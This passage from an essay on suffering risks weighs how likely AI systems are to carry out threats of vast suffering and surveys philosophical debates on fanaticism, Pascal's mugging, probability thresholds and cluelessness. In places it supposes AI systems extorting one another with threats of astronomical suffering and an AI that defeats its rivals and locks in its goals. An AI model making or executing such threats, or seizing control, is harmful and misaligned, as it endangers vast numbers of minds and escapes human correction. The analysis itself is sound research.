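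Another commenter, David Mathers, noted that some scenarios are more plausible than Carol's because people would have lasting reasons to bring them about. This only partly supports the proponents' case, because AI systems could have lasting reasons to make threats but would usually have reasons to avoid carrying them out.

### Many routes to suffering, fewer to executed threats

Some proponents do give reasons for thinking the probability isn't negligible. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that s-risks could come about in many independent ways. For example, factory farming could still spread even if digital minds turned out to be impossible. If there were 20 independent routes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of at least one s-risk would be about 2 percent.

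This is a good reply to someone who dismisses all s-risks, but it has little bearing on executed threats. If only one of the 20 routes involves threats, the chance of an s-risk from an executed threat is still 1 in 1,000. The other 19 routes only raise the break-even execution rate.

AI systems might carry out a threat for several reasons. The target may wrongly think the threatener is bluffing, two commitments may clash, the threatener may be spiteful, or a system may malfunction. If each of these caused 1 in 10,000 threats to be carried out, the total would be about 1 in 2,500. But they are not fully independent, because all of them require a threat, and most require a target that cares about suffering. If digital minds can't suffer, all of them become less likely to cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

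The Center for Reducing Suffering also argues that deliberate, incidental and natural suffering are all familiar from history, and that new technology and larger populations could make each of them worse. People have sometimes carried out threats by harming hostages after their demands were refused. But history is least useful for judging whether AI systems could use mutual inspection and binding treaties to avoid the failures that make people carry out threats, which is the question sceptics consider most important.

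### The chance that an argument is wrong

Sceptics who put the execution rate extremely close to zero face a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

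In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then slightly more than one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

Such flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous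 black hole. The chance of a mistake in the physicist's reasoning must be vastly greater than that.

Ord and colleagues judge how likely an argument is to be flawed by dividing it into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the claim that AI systems hardly ever carry out threats, the theory might be that rational agents avoid wasteful conflict, and the model would describe how well they can inspect one another and keep agreements. Suppose we are 98 percent sure that the theory is adequate, 98 percent sure of the model if the theory is adequate, and 99 percent sure of the calculations. The chance that all three hold is then about 95 percent, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of a flaw.

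If the sceptic's argument implies a rate of one in a trillion, and the rate would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, the overall rate is about

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

This is 50 million times the sceptic's figure. But with the earlier illustrative numbers, threats would still contribute only a twentieth as much as incidental suffering. The sceptic was wrong to treat the rate as practically zero, but may still be right that threats aren't the largest source of suffering.

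Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for flaws in an extremely low estimate is more likely to raise it than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. The effect reverses for estimates close to 100 percent, so a proponent who is nearly certain of some step in the argument should lower that figure.

A second, independent argument can lower the floor. If two such arguments each have a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 percent, and the overall rate falls to about 1 in 400,000. But the sceptics' arguments may not be independent. If they all assume that AI systems understand one another well, a single mistake could undermine them all.

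We also can't raise every low probability just because we might be mistaken. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). If we gave each of a thousand mutually exclusive possibilities a probability above 1 percent, the total would be more than 10, when it can't exceed 1. So we need a particular reason to take a possibility seriously. We have some reasons to take executed threats seriously, such as the danger of clashing commitments, but we can't work out from them what the rate would be if the sceptics were wrong.

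The floor matters most for the largest threats, just as errors by threateners do. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that threateners don't use the lowest probability that still works, and that the rate of execution would then be 1 in 1,000 however severe the threat. This possibility adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected rate. For a threat a billion times as severe as the demand, the expected harm from a refusal is about 10,000 times the demand, and it keeps growing with severity.

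### A penalty on claims to affect vast numbers

The expected harm would stop growing if the probability fell in proportion to the number of beings at stake. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a reason why some probabilities should fall this way. If one person decides the fate of a million others, at least a million people are not in that position, so someone picked at random is very unlikely to be the one who decides. Before looking at any evidence, we should therefore give at most about a 1 in N chance to the claim that we will decide the fate of N others. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty".

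The penalty cancels the size of the claim, so the expected number of lives saved depends only on the strength of the evidence. Suppose someone shows us evidence that is a billion times more likely if we can save N lives than if we can't. The probability that we can rises from 1 in N to a billion in N, and the expected number of lives saved is a billion, whether N is 10²⁰ or 10⁴⁰.

Yudkowsky describes an awkward consequence of the penalty. A physicist discovers simple equations that fit all the observations of dark energy. A colleague notices that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support an unimaginably large population, whose existence would depend on what we do now. The penalty makes it so improbable that we have so much influence that the physicist rejects the equations, however well they fit.

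But the penalty is easier to overcome when the numbers are limited by the size of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived will decide whether it happens. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes evidence as strong as correctly predicting 226 coin flips in a row. He thinks we get such evidence just by looking around a room, because hardly any of those 10⁸⁰ centuries would contain experiences like ours. This assumes that we can take our experiences at face value. If most people with such experiences live in simulations of the past, our influence on the future is much smaller.

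Kaas raises a different difficulty, which is that the penalty depends on a disputed theory about how to reason from one's own place in the world. If we give other theories some probability, large numbers can dominate the expected value again, much as they did when we allowed for flaws in the sceptics' arguments.

In any case, the penalty applies to claims about our own influence. It gives us a reason to doubt that we can prevent astronomical suffering, but no reason to doubt that the suffering will happen. The penalty wouldn't apply to a bystander with no influence who thought an executed threat quite likely. It also applies to anyone who hopes to prevent incidental suffering across a galaxy, so it hardly changes how preventing that suffering compares with preventing executed threats.

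### When the probability is a range

Some philosophers would say that the evidence supports a range of probabilities for the execution rate rather than a single one. On a common version of this view, one option is better than another only if it is better for every probability in the range. The table uses the earlier illustrative numbers to show how a wide range affects the comparison.

| Execution rate | Suffering from threats compared with incidental suffering |
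|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 times as much |
| 1 in 1,000 | the same |
| 1 in 1 million | a thousandth |
| 1 in 1 billion | a millionth |

If the range of rates runs from 1 in 100 to one in a billion, we can't tell whether executed threats or incidental suffering contributes more. A narrower range might be enough to tell. For example, if every rate in the range is below 1 in 10,000, incidental suffering contributes more at all of them, even though the highest rate may be thousands of times the lowest.

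The average over the range depends on how we weight the probabilities in it. If we give equal weight to the two ends, the average is about 1 in 200, and the expected suffering from threats is five times the expected incidental suffering. If we spread the weight evenly over all the orders of magnitude between them, the average is about 1 in 1,600, and the ratio falls to about 0.6. Someone who thinks that probabilities should always be precise will choose one set of weights, but a defender of ranges will ask what evidence supports that choice.

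### Efforts that could backfire

If we are uncertain about the rate, we may also be uncertain whether an action helps at all. As Christiano and Wei Dai discussed, agents who hate suffering give others a reason to threaten it, but they may also reduce suffering overall. Agents who are concerned about suffering but have little power could be an especially bad case, because others can exploit their concern and they can do little to protect anyone.

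A campaign that persuades developers to build AI systems that care more about suffering might reduce incidental suffering by 10 percent but also lead to 10 percent more threats. If 1 in 1,000 threats is carried out, the two effects cancel. The benefit is ten times the harm if the rate is 1 in 10,000, but only a tenth of the harm if it is 1 in 100. Someone whose estimated range includes all three rates can't say whether the campaign would be good or bad.

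Research on bargaining could backfire too. If it halved the execution rate but tripled the number of threats by making them more credible, the number of executed threats would rise by half.

Philosophers call this general problem cluelessness. In his guide to s-risks, DiGiovanni describes it as an objection to all such work, since the long-term effects of an action may depend on things that people today can't foresee. He replies that we could look for conditions that will last a very long time once they begin. For example, an AI system that defeated its rivals might lock in its own goals permanently. We would then need to predict only which lasting condition our actions make more likely, rather than everything that happens afterwards. He admits that it may be very hard to tell which conditions are more prone to s-risks. He also suggests putting future people, who will know more, in a better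 position to prevent s-risks.

DiGiovanni's more recent work is much more pessimistic. His concern is unawareness, which means that many possible consequences of an action have occurred to us only vaguely or not at all. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, he tries to extend expected value to include these consequences. He argues that the result is so imprecise that we can't rank any strategy above another if we care only about the good of everyone, now and in the future.

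Suppose the known effects of bargaining research would reduce expected suffering by 1 percent. If the effects we haven't thought of could range from a 50 percent fall to a 50 percent rise, the total effect is between a 51 percent fall and a 49 percent rise. We could conclude that the research reduces expected suffering if we assumed that the unknown effects cancel out, but DiGiovanni sees no good reason to assume this. Researchers have often discovered a consideration that made a promising plan look harmful, and we may learn something from each new discovery about the considerations we are still missing.

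Critics answer that if the discoveries tend to point in one direction, we should adjust our estimate in that direction and keep using it. Another objection is that the argument doesn't make clear when we should stop trusting our best guesses, since people trust theirs in ordinary decisions despite being unaware of many of the consequences. DiGiovanni thinks intuition is more reliable on a small scale, where we have experience of how things turn out, than on a cosmic one.

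*Cluelessness*, his summary of the argument, denies that the argument makes all our actions pointless, because we could still have other reasons to act, such as obligations to particular people. The argument also applies to efforts to prevent extinction or to protect digital workers, so a sceptic who uses it against work on executed threats can't recommend those efforts as doing more good in the long run.

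## The charge of fanaticism

Someone who has an estimate of the probability that a threat will be executed, even a rough one, must still decide how much it should affect their choices. Critics object that it is fanatical to let a minute chance of vast suffering outweigh certain harms. Philosophers have stated this objection precisely, and they disagree about whether fanaticism is a mistake.

### What fanaticism means

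*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) starts from an everyday choice. Kayla has a cough that is probably an allergy but could be COVID-19. She skips her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there. Her sacrifice will very probably achieve nothing, but it can still be right, since infecting him would be far worse than disappointing her mother.

Fanaticism is the view that such trade-offs have no limit. On this view, for any good outcome and any probability above zero, some finite outcome is so good that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the first outcome for certain. Negative fanaticism is the same claim about losses. For any certain loss and any probability above zero, some finite loss is so bad that accepting the certain loss is better than facing that probability of the worse one.

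The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a more vivid version of the claim, in which a gamble almost always leads to hundreds of millions of years of peace and happiness but has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to extreme suffering. A negative fanatic would choose a certain, miserable future over this gamble if the possible suffering were bad enough. The definition doesn't specify how bad it must be, so being a fanatic doesn't commit someone to giving in to any particular threat.

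Tarsney expects many people to find negative fanaticism less counterintuitive than the positive kind. But the formal arguments apply equally to both, and in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) find the two about equally counterintuitive for many kinds of value. Anyone who follows expected value and thinks that outcomes can be bad without limit is a negative fanatic, since a large enough loss can make up for any small probability.

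### Pascal's mugging

Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging shows how someone could exploit a fanatic. A mugger stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal but has forgotten his gun. He asks for Pascal's wallet anyway and promises to bring back something worth more the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until he claims to have magic powers and offers an enormous number of extra days of happy life. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that this is true, an offer of a thousand quadrillion days has an expected value of 1,000 happy days. That is worth far more to him than his wallet, so he hands it over.

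The mugger could just as well have made a threat. If Bob weighs threats by probability times size, Alice can get her $1,000 by making a larger threat instead of a more believable one. Bob would pay to prevent the destruction of $1 quadrillion even if he saw only a one-in-a-trillion chance that she would carry it out. An AI system with this policy would reward whoever made the largest threat, and would probably receive more threats as a result.

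The case for worrying about executed threats can look similar. People who choose what to work on by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size may favor whoever describes the worst possibility, as Thorstad's example of the torturing dictator Carol suggests.

But acting on a small probability isn't always like paying Pascal's mugger. Fanaticism concerns cases where the stakes grow and the probability stays the same. In a mugging, the probability can fall as the stakes grow, because a liar can name a bigger number just as easily. If Pascal thinks that each tenfold increase in the reward makes the mugger's claim more than ten times less likely, he can follow expected value and keep his wallet. He also has a reason not to become known as someone who pays. Neither point applies to planning for asteroids, since nobody gains by making an asteroid sound larger, and preparing for one doesn't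 attract others.

Executed threats involve both kinds of problem. Researchers who ask how often AI systems will carry out threats are considering a long shot, using evidence from bargaining theory, experiments and history. An AI system that receives a threat is in Pascal's position. Someone could therefore work on preventing executed threats and still want AI systems to refuse extortion.

Separating the two protects a fanatic from muggers only if the probability falls fast enough as the promise grows. If Pascal believes there is at least a one in 10³⁰ chance that the mugger would keep his promise, however large it is, some promise will be big enough to make Pascal pay.

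### Fifty thousand reasonable trades

Some arguments for fanaticism don't assume that people should follow expected value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying woman to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years but has a 99.9 percent chance of working. This looks like an excellent trade, and she accepts. Next he offers 100 years, with the probability again reduced by 0.1 percent, and so on. After 50,000 trades she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

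Beckstead and Thomas point out that the argument also works for suffering. In that version, she starts with a tiny chance of an unimaginable amount of suffering. Each trade cuts the amount to a tenth and makes the suffering about 0.1 percent more likely.

| Trades made | Years of suffering | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
| 25,000 | 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 73 billion |
| 40,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
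| 49,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37 percent |
| 50,000 | 1 | certain |

Each trade seems worth making, but by the end she has accepted a guaranteed year of suffering to avoid a harm that almost certainly would never have happened. If each trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, negative fanaticism follows.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that everyone must accept one of three unattractive views. Recklessness, their name for fanaticism, means accepting every trade in the series and concluding that the last ticket is better than the first. Timidity means refusing at least one trade, however much suffering it would remove and however little it would raise the probability. Non-transitivity means accepting every trade but denying that this makes the last ticket better than the first.

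Timidity is harder to accept than it may look. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of producing a winning ticket, which would save 1,000 lives. The prize is then changed so that a winning ticket has a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1 percent chance of saving 999. That is surely an improvement. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who prefers the original raffle has to say which change made things worse.

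Denying transitivity raises a different problem. People who prefer B to A, C to B and A to C can be persuaded to pay a little for each trade from A to B to C and back to A, ending with what they started with but less money. Beckstead and Thomas don't favor denying transitivity, but they think the problems with the alternatives make it reasonable to take the option more seriously.

### When everyone's chances are the same

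Tarsney finds a different argument for fanaticism more compelling, although it doesn't ultimately convince him. The argument involves two scenarios, each with a trillion groups of 1,000 people. In the first, a lottery picks one group, and everyone in it suffers terribly. In the second, there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that everyone in every group suffers terribly, and otherwise nobody does. Each person has the same chance of suffering in both.

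If two options are equally bad whenever they give every individual the same chances, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for a quadrillion people is as bad as certain suffering for 1,000. Adding extra victims to the unlikely disaster makes it worse than the certain one. The same reasoning applies to any probability, however small.

A critic can reply that it also matters how people's fates are linked. In Tarsney's example, a black hole will destroy the Earth, and humanity can build only one of two starships to escape it. Two theories of physics are equally likely. One design works only if the universe is full of other civilizations, and the other works only if we are alone. The choice of ship doesn't change anyone's chance of survival, but it seems reasonable to prefer the second design, because then some civilization will almost certainly survive. This reply requires accepting that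 one option can be worse than another even though it is worse for nobody in particular.

### Consistency at different scales

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) admits that people might refuse one of the devil's trades and consider this only a minor drawback of rejecting fanaticism. It therefore asks whether they can reject fanaticism consistently.

His argument also works for suffering. Suppose Carla would never accept 1,000 years of suffering to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of any larger amount. She might still accept one minute of suffering to avoid the same chance of some enormous amount. Multiplying both amounts in this second choice by 526 million turns the minute into 1,000 years. The probabilities and the ratio between the amounts stay the same, but Carla now makes the opposite choice.

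She could avoid this inconsistency by refusing to accept even a minute, or any shorter time. But then her choices must change abruptly somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty. There would be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that she would consider no amount of suffering at the lower probability worse than a pinprick at the higher one.

Critics of fanaticism can deny that a choice has to stay the same when everything at stake grows in proportion. Choices about money often do change, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. Wilkinson replies that moral value is different, since one more life matters as much in a large population as in a small one. Critics can also accept the abrupt change and point out that fanatics have one too, between a probability of zero and any positive probability, however small. Wilkinson thinks this is less troubling because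 the impossible and the possible differ in kind.

### Distant galaxies and the ancient Indus Valley

People who reject fanaticism may also have to let their choices depend on what happens in places they can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case about creating happy lives in our own galaxy, which can be adapted to suffering. Suppose there is some chance that an unreachable galaxy contains a million suffering minds, and we have to choose between two policies.

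| | Distant galaxy contains suffering | A trillion times less likely possibility | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering minds in the distant galaxy | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A adds | 1 million trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B adds | 0 | 1 million | 0 |

Policy A seems obviously worse than Policy B, because it adds a trillion times as many suffering minds with a trillion times the probability. But in total, Policy A leads to an enormous amount of suffering in the first column only, while Policy B leads to a million suffering minds in the first two columns, so suffering is very slightly more likely under Policy B. Timid people think that sometimes no increase in the amount of suffering can make up for such a small difference in probability. In a case like that, they couldn't say that Policy A was worse.

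Proponents could answer that distant suffering doesn't count when we choose what to do here. But that is hard to reconcile with the view that suffering is equally bad wherever it happens, which is part of why they care about suffering on a cosmic scale.

Wilkinson has a related argument about the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilization that archaeologists still know little about. It relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone agrees that we should prefer an option that dominates the alternative. Wilkinson shows that if we were uncertain enough about how much good and bad happened in the Indus Valley, the fanatical option would dominate the other once we counted that past value too.

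Someone who rejects fanaticism would then have to choose the fanatical option. But she would also know that she would change her mind if archaeologists settled what had happened, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks this is deeply irrational. A critic can deny that we must now make the choice we know we would make with more information, but that means acting against what we expect to conclude later.

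### Gambles worse than anything they can lead to

The main formal case against fanaticism starts from a very old puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If it takes one toss, the result is 2 years of suffering; if it takes two tosses, 4 years; if it takes three, 8 years; and so on. The expected suffering is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. By expected value, the game is therefore worse than any of its possible results, even though it is certain to end in one of them.

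The puzzle doesn't depend on expected value. For any loss, a negative fanatic can find a second loss so bad that a half chance of it is worse than a certainty of the first, then a third so bad that a quarter chance of it is worse than a certainty of the second, and so on. We can use this series to build a game that is worse than any of its possible outcomes.

Fanatics can then choose badly even by their own standards. Suppose the St. Petersburg game uses a green coin, and a blue coin decides a second game that is four times as bad, with 8 years of suffering if the first toss is heads, 16 if the first heads comes on the second toss, and so on. A fanatic sees the blue result and must either accept it or play the green game. If the blue result is 64 years, he accepts it, because the green game has infinite expected suffering. He would accept any other blue result for the same reason, so his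 policy leads to four times as much suffering, at every probability, as always playing green.

The problem gets worse if he can plan ahead. Before either coin is tossed, someone offers him a third game that is twice as bad as the green one and involves no further choices. He accepts because he knows he would otherwise end up with the blue result. Tarsney uses a sequence like this to argue that fanatical preferences are irrational.

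A fanatic might answer that he can resolve in advance to play the green game and stick to the plan. Tarsney doubts that an earlier decision gives anyone a reason to do what they now think is worse. He thinks a more promising reply is that, with infinitely many possibilities, even a rational person can't always avoid ending up with a worse option. But that reply has a serious drawback, since one purpose of a theory of rationality is to help people get what they want.

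### When infinite suffering takes over

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of enough finite suffering is worse than a guaranteed harm, the same chance of infinite suffering must be worse still. So any probability of infinite suffering is worse than any guaranteed finite amount.

This is awkward for proponents who rely on fanaticism. Unless they can completely rule out infinite suffering, they would have to put even the most far-fetched source of it ahead of executed threats of finite size. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that is nearly certain infinite value is impossible but keeps spending almost everything trying to achieve it, because it can never be completely sure. A civilization afraid of infinite suffering could likewise spend almost everything trying to prevent it.

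One reply is that actions that help in finite cases would usually help in infinite ones too. Our choices might then stay much the same, but the main reason to prevent an executed threat would no longer be the suffering it was most likely to cause.

### Russell's analysis

The arguments from distant places seem to rely on the principle, often called separability, that what happens in places we can't affect should make no difference to which option is better. Russell shows that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance if the number of lives is all that matters. His example is about happy lives, but it works for suffering too.

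Lottery W depends on how many tosses a coin takes to land heads. It creates 2 suffering minds if the coin takes one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each outcome has one fewer suffering mind: 1, 3, 7 and so on. X and Y are each clearly better than W. By separability, X in our galaxy and Y in a distant one should therefore be better than W in both.

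But we can link X and Y by tossing one extra coin. The table shows what happens if the extra coin lands heads. If it lands tails, X and Y swap places.

| First heads on toss | W | X | Y | X and Y together | W in both galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

X and Y each still have a 1 in 2 chance of creating 1 mind, a 1 in 4 chance of creating 3, and so on. But X and Y together always create exactly as many suffering minds as W in both galaxies, so they are equally bad and can't also be better.

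Russell finds a similar problem with the Indus Valley argument. It relies on the principle that we should already make whatever choice we would make after learning more. Combined with stochastic dominance, this principle implies that fanaticism is false. Defenders of fanaticism can avoid the problem by applying both principles only to cases with a finite number of possibilities. Russell accepts that these restricted arguments work, but he sees no clear reason why the principles should hold only in finite cases. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks every consistent view is strange.

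One of Russell's models is especially relevant to suffering. Suppose n is the number of happy lives minus the number of suffering lives, and someone chooses whatever has the highest average value of

u(n) = −2^(−n)

Adding the same number of distant lives to every outcome never changes this person's choices. Starting from n = 0, one happy life raises u by 0.5, and no number of happy lives can raise it by as much as 1. So this person prefers one happy life for certain to a 50 percent chance of any number of them. One suffering life lowers u by 1, and ten lower it by 1,023, so this person would accept one suffering life for certain to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten. Because u has no lower limit, this person is a negative fanatic but not a fanatic about gains.

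Russell proves more generally that several plausible principles, none of which mentions fanaticism, together imply that at least one of positive and negative fanaticism is true. So a critic of the threat argument can't assume that a good reason to reject long shots at happiness is also a reason to ignore small risks of suffering.

### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) argues that people should keep rejecting fanaticism unless they find very strong reasons to accept it. Barrett asks us to choose between a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research would produce a billion happy lives in expectation, but he thinks common sense clearly favors the charity.

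Wilkinson warns that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who treat 1 percent as zero may also misjudge a chance of one in a trillion. Barrett accepts that first impressions can mislead, but thinks fanaticism looks worse the longer we reflect on it, because it leads to the St. Petersburg paradox and the pursuit of infinite value.

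His defence doesn't require him to refute every argument for fanaticism, because he holds that some count only against particular ways of rejecting it and others create nearly the same problems for fanatics. If accepting and rejecting fanaticism both violate an attractive principle, that principle gives us no reason to become fanatics.

Barrett is most sympathetic to a view that ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference, rather than tiny chances of an enormous outcome. Suppose there is already a 1 percent chance that the 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever we do, and the research raises that chance by 10⁻¹⁸. The outcome is no longer very improbable, so a rule that ignored only improbable outcomes would count the research in full. But the chance that our donation makes the difference is as small as before, and Barrett thinks we should still choose the charity.

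### Why anti-fanaticism can't go all the way

Tarsney agrees that most real choices involve small changes in probability. A vote, for example, very slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, whether that chance was high or low, rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of victory. He argues that nobody can ignore all such small changes and still have coherent preferences.

Four possibilities are enough to show his proof. Suppose a person always accepts a 1 in 4 risk of more suffering, however much more, if there is less suffering in every other case. A lottery picks one of four equally likely tickets, and the table gives the years of suffering each ticket leads to.

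| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After two | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| After three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| After four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade takes a year of suffering from three tickets and adds three years to the other. The person accepts every trade and ends up where they started. They prefer each row to the one before it, including the first row when they return to it.

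Nobody would ignore a 1 in 4 risk, but the same thing happens with smaller risks. With a trillion tickets, a trade could remove a year from all but one ticket and add almost a trillion years to that one. Someone who ignored one-in-a-trillion risks would accept each of a trillion such trades. Barrett's preferred view can lead to the same cycle of trades if the difference each trade makes is measured from the status quo left by the previous one.

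An opponent of fanaticism could accept circular preferences. Exploiting them would take about a trillion trades, so they might never cause trouble in practice. Tarsney still considers accepting them a very serious drawback. The opponent could instead claim that some outcome is so bad that nothing could be worse, not even the same outcome with an extra hour of pain. Or they could oppose fanaticism only when the result of one option is certain. That would be coherent, but it would hardly ever apply, because the amount of future suffering is uncertain whatever we do.

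### A permissive middle view

Tarsney concludes that rationality rules out both extremes but allows a wide range of attitudes between them. One person can rationally give great weight to a one-in-a-trillion chance of vast suffering, while another can rationally give it very little.

Someone can behave like a fanatic in almost any situation they are likely to meet. They could follow expected value up to some unimaginably large amount of suffering and give further increases less and less weight, or they could leave some preferences unsettled and not decide in advance where they would stop. But they can't follow expected value without any limit, because of games like the St. Petersburg game. A person may instead ignore many small risks of vast suffering, but they have to refuse at least one of the trades that would otherwise lead them round in a circle.

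Leaving preferences unsettled is risky too, because a person with no preference between A and B might trade A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A. Tarsney answers that they must plan to avoid this, so that after turning down A they no longer accept anything clearly worse than A.

The middle view also has drawbacks. It conflicts with the principle that only individual chances matter, and it requires us to accept that a rational person may have no preference between two options. It also gives little guidance about executed threats, since it allows people with the same evidence to disagree about whether to work on them. Tarsney separately argues that, because we are uncertain about the rest of the world, many rules often agree with expected value in practice, which limits this freedom.

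### When the threat argument needs fanaticism

Someone can believe that executed threats are the largest source of expected suffering without being a fanatic, because that belief is about the size of an expected value. Fanaticism becomes relevant when they use the expected value to decide what to do, and how relevant it is depends on the probability that threats are executed.

Suppose incidental suffering has a 1 in 10 chance of happening. The table shows how severe an executed threat must be to contribute as much to expected suffering.

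| Probability of an executed threat | Severity compared with incidental suffering |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| 1 in a trillion | 100 billion times |

If the probability is 1 in 100, acting on the argument takes only ordinary prudence. People insure their homes against fires that are a tenth as likely, and almost no rule for ignoring small probabilities would exclude a risk this large. Critics who reject the argument at this probability have to dispute the estimates or the claim that anyone can reduce the risk.

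At one in a trillion, someone who acts on the argument must let a remote possibility of extreme suffering outweigh much more likely but less severe suffering. Such choices make people uneasy about fanaticism, although a person could accept this one and still refuse at some lower probability. The estimates also become harder to defend. A larger universe wouldn't help, because it would increase both kinds of suffering. Even if the threatener used all the resources in the universe and incidental suffering involved only a thousandth of them, the threatened suffering would have to be 100 million times as intense as the incidental suffering.

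A high probability of an executed threat doesn't always remove the problem, because one person may be able to reduce it only slightly. If the chance of an executed threat is 1 in 100 and a donation reduces it by one part in 10 billion, the donation has about one chance in a trillion of preventing the threat. If a research field could reduce the same risk by a tenth, its chance of preventing the threat would be 1 in 1,000, and a government could fund it for the same reasons people buy fire insurance.

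## Ignoring small probabilities, capping disvalue, and background uncertainty

People who don't want remote chances to settle their decisions need an alternative to expected value. They could ignore small probabilities, cap the disvalue of any outcome, or rule out only those options that are worse in every respect.

One example can test all three rules. A donor can fund one of two projects. The workers project will certainly spare 10 digital workers a life of suffering. The threat project has a probability p of preventing an executed threat that would put 10²⁰ minds through equally bad lives. Even if p is one in a trillion, the threat project prevents 100 million such lives on average, so someone who follows expected value would choose it.

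### Probability thresholds

The 18th-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St. Petersburg game, proposed small-probability discounting, which counts very small probabilities as zero. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes several proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignored. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the right threshold can vary somewhat from person to person.

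If p is one in a million, a donor who uses Buffon's threshold treats it as zero and chooses the workers. Monton's threshold is 200 billion times lower, so a donor who uses it would choose the threat project even if p were one in a trillion. Someone who believes in ignoring small probabilities can therefore still agree with the proponents.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities but don't have to. On his view, two donors with the same evidence could choose different projects and both be rational.

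Kosonen doubts that any threshold excludes all the objectionable choices and only those. Under Monton's threshold, a 1 in 1 quadrillion chance of a bad enough threat outweighs any certain harm, while a 1 in 3 quadrillion chance of the same threat is ignored. A vague threshold would make the change less abrupt, but some very small chances of a bad enough threat would still outweigh certain harms.

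### The grouping problem

Whether a probability falls below a threshold can depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities. Suppose the chance of an executed threat is 1 in 1,000, and a researcher divides that outcome into equally likely scenarios.

| How the researcher describes the threat | Scenarios | Chance of each | With Buffon's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executed threat | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Counts |
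| Also by who makes it | 5 | 1 in 5,000 | Counts |
| Also by what they demand | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored |

The danger is the same in every row, but the donor ignores all of it in the last row. A sceptic could get any threat ignored by adding details to its description, and a proponent could reverse this by leaving them out. The same applies to incidental suffering.

One possible solution is to treat outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad. This combines the 100 scenarios only if the threats are exactly equally severe. If each threat has a slightly different number of victims, there are still 100 separate outcomes.

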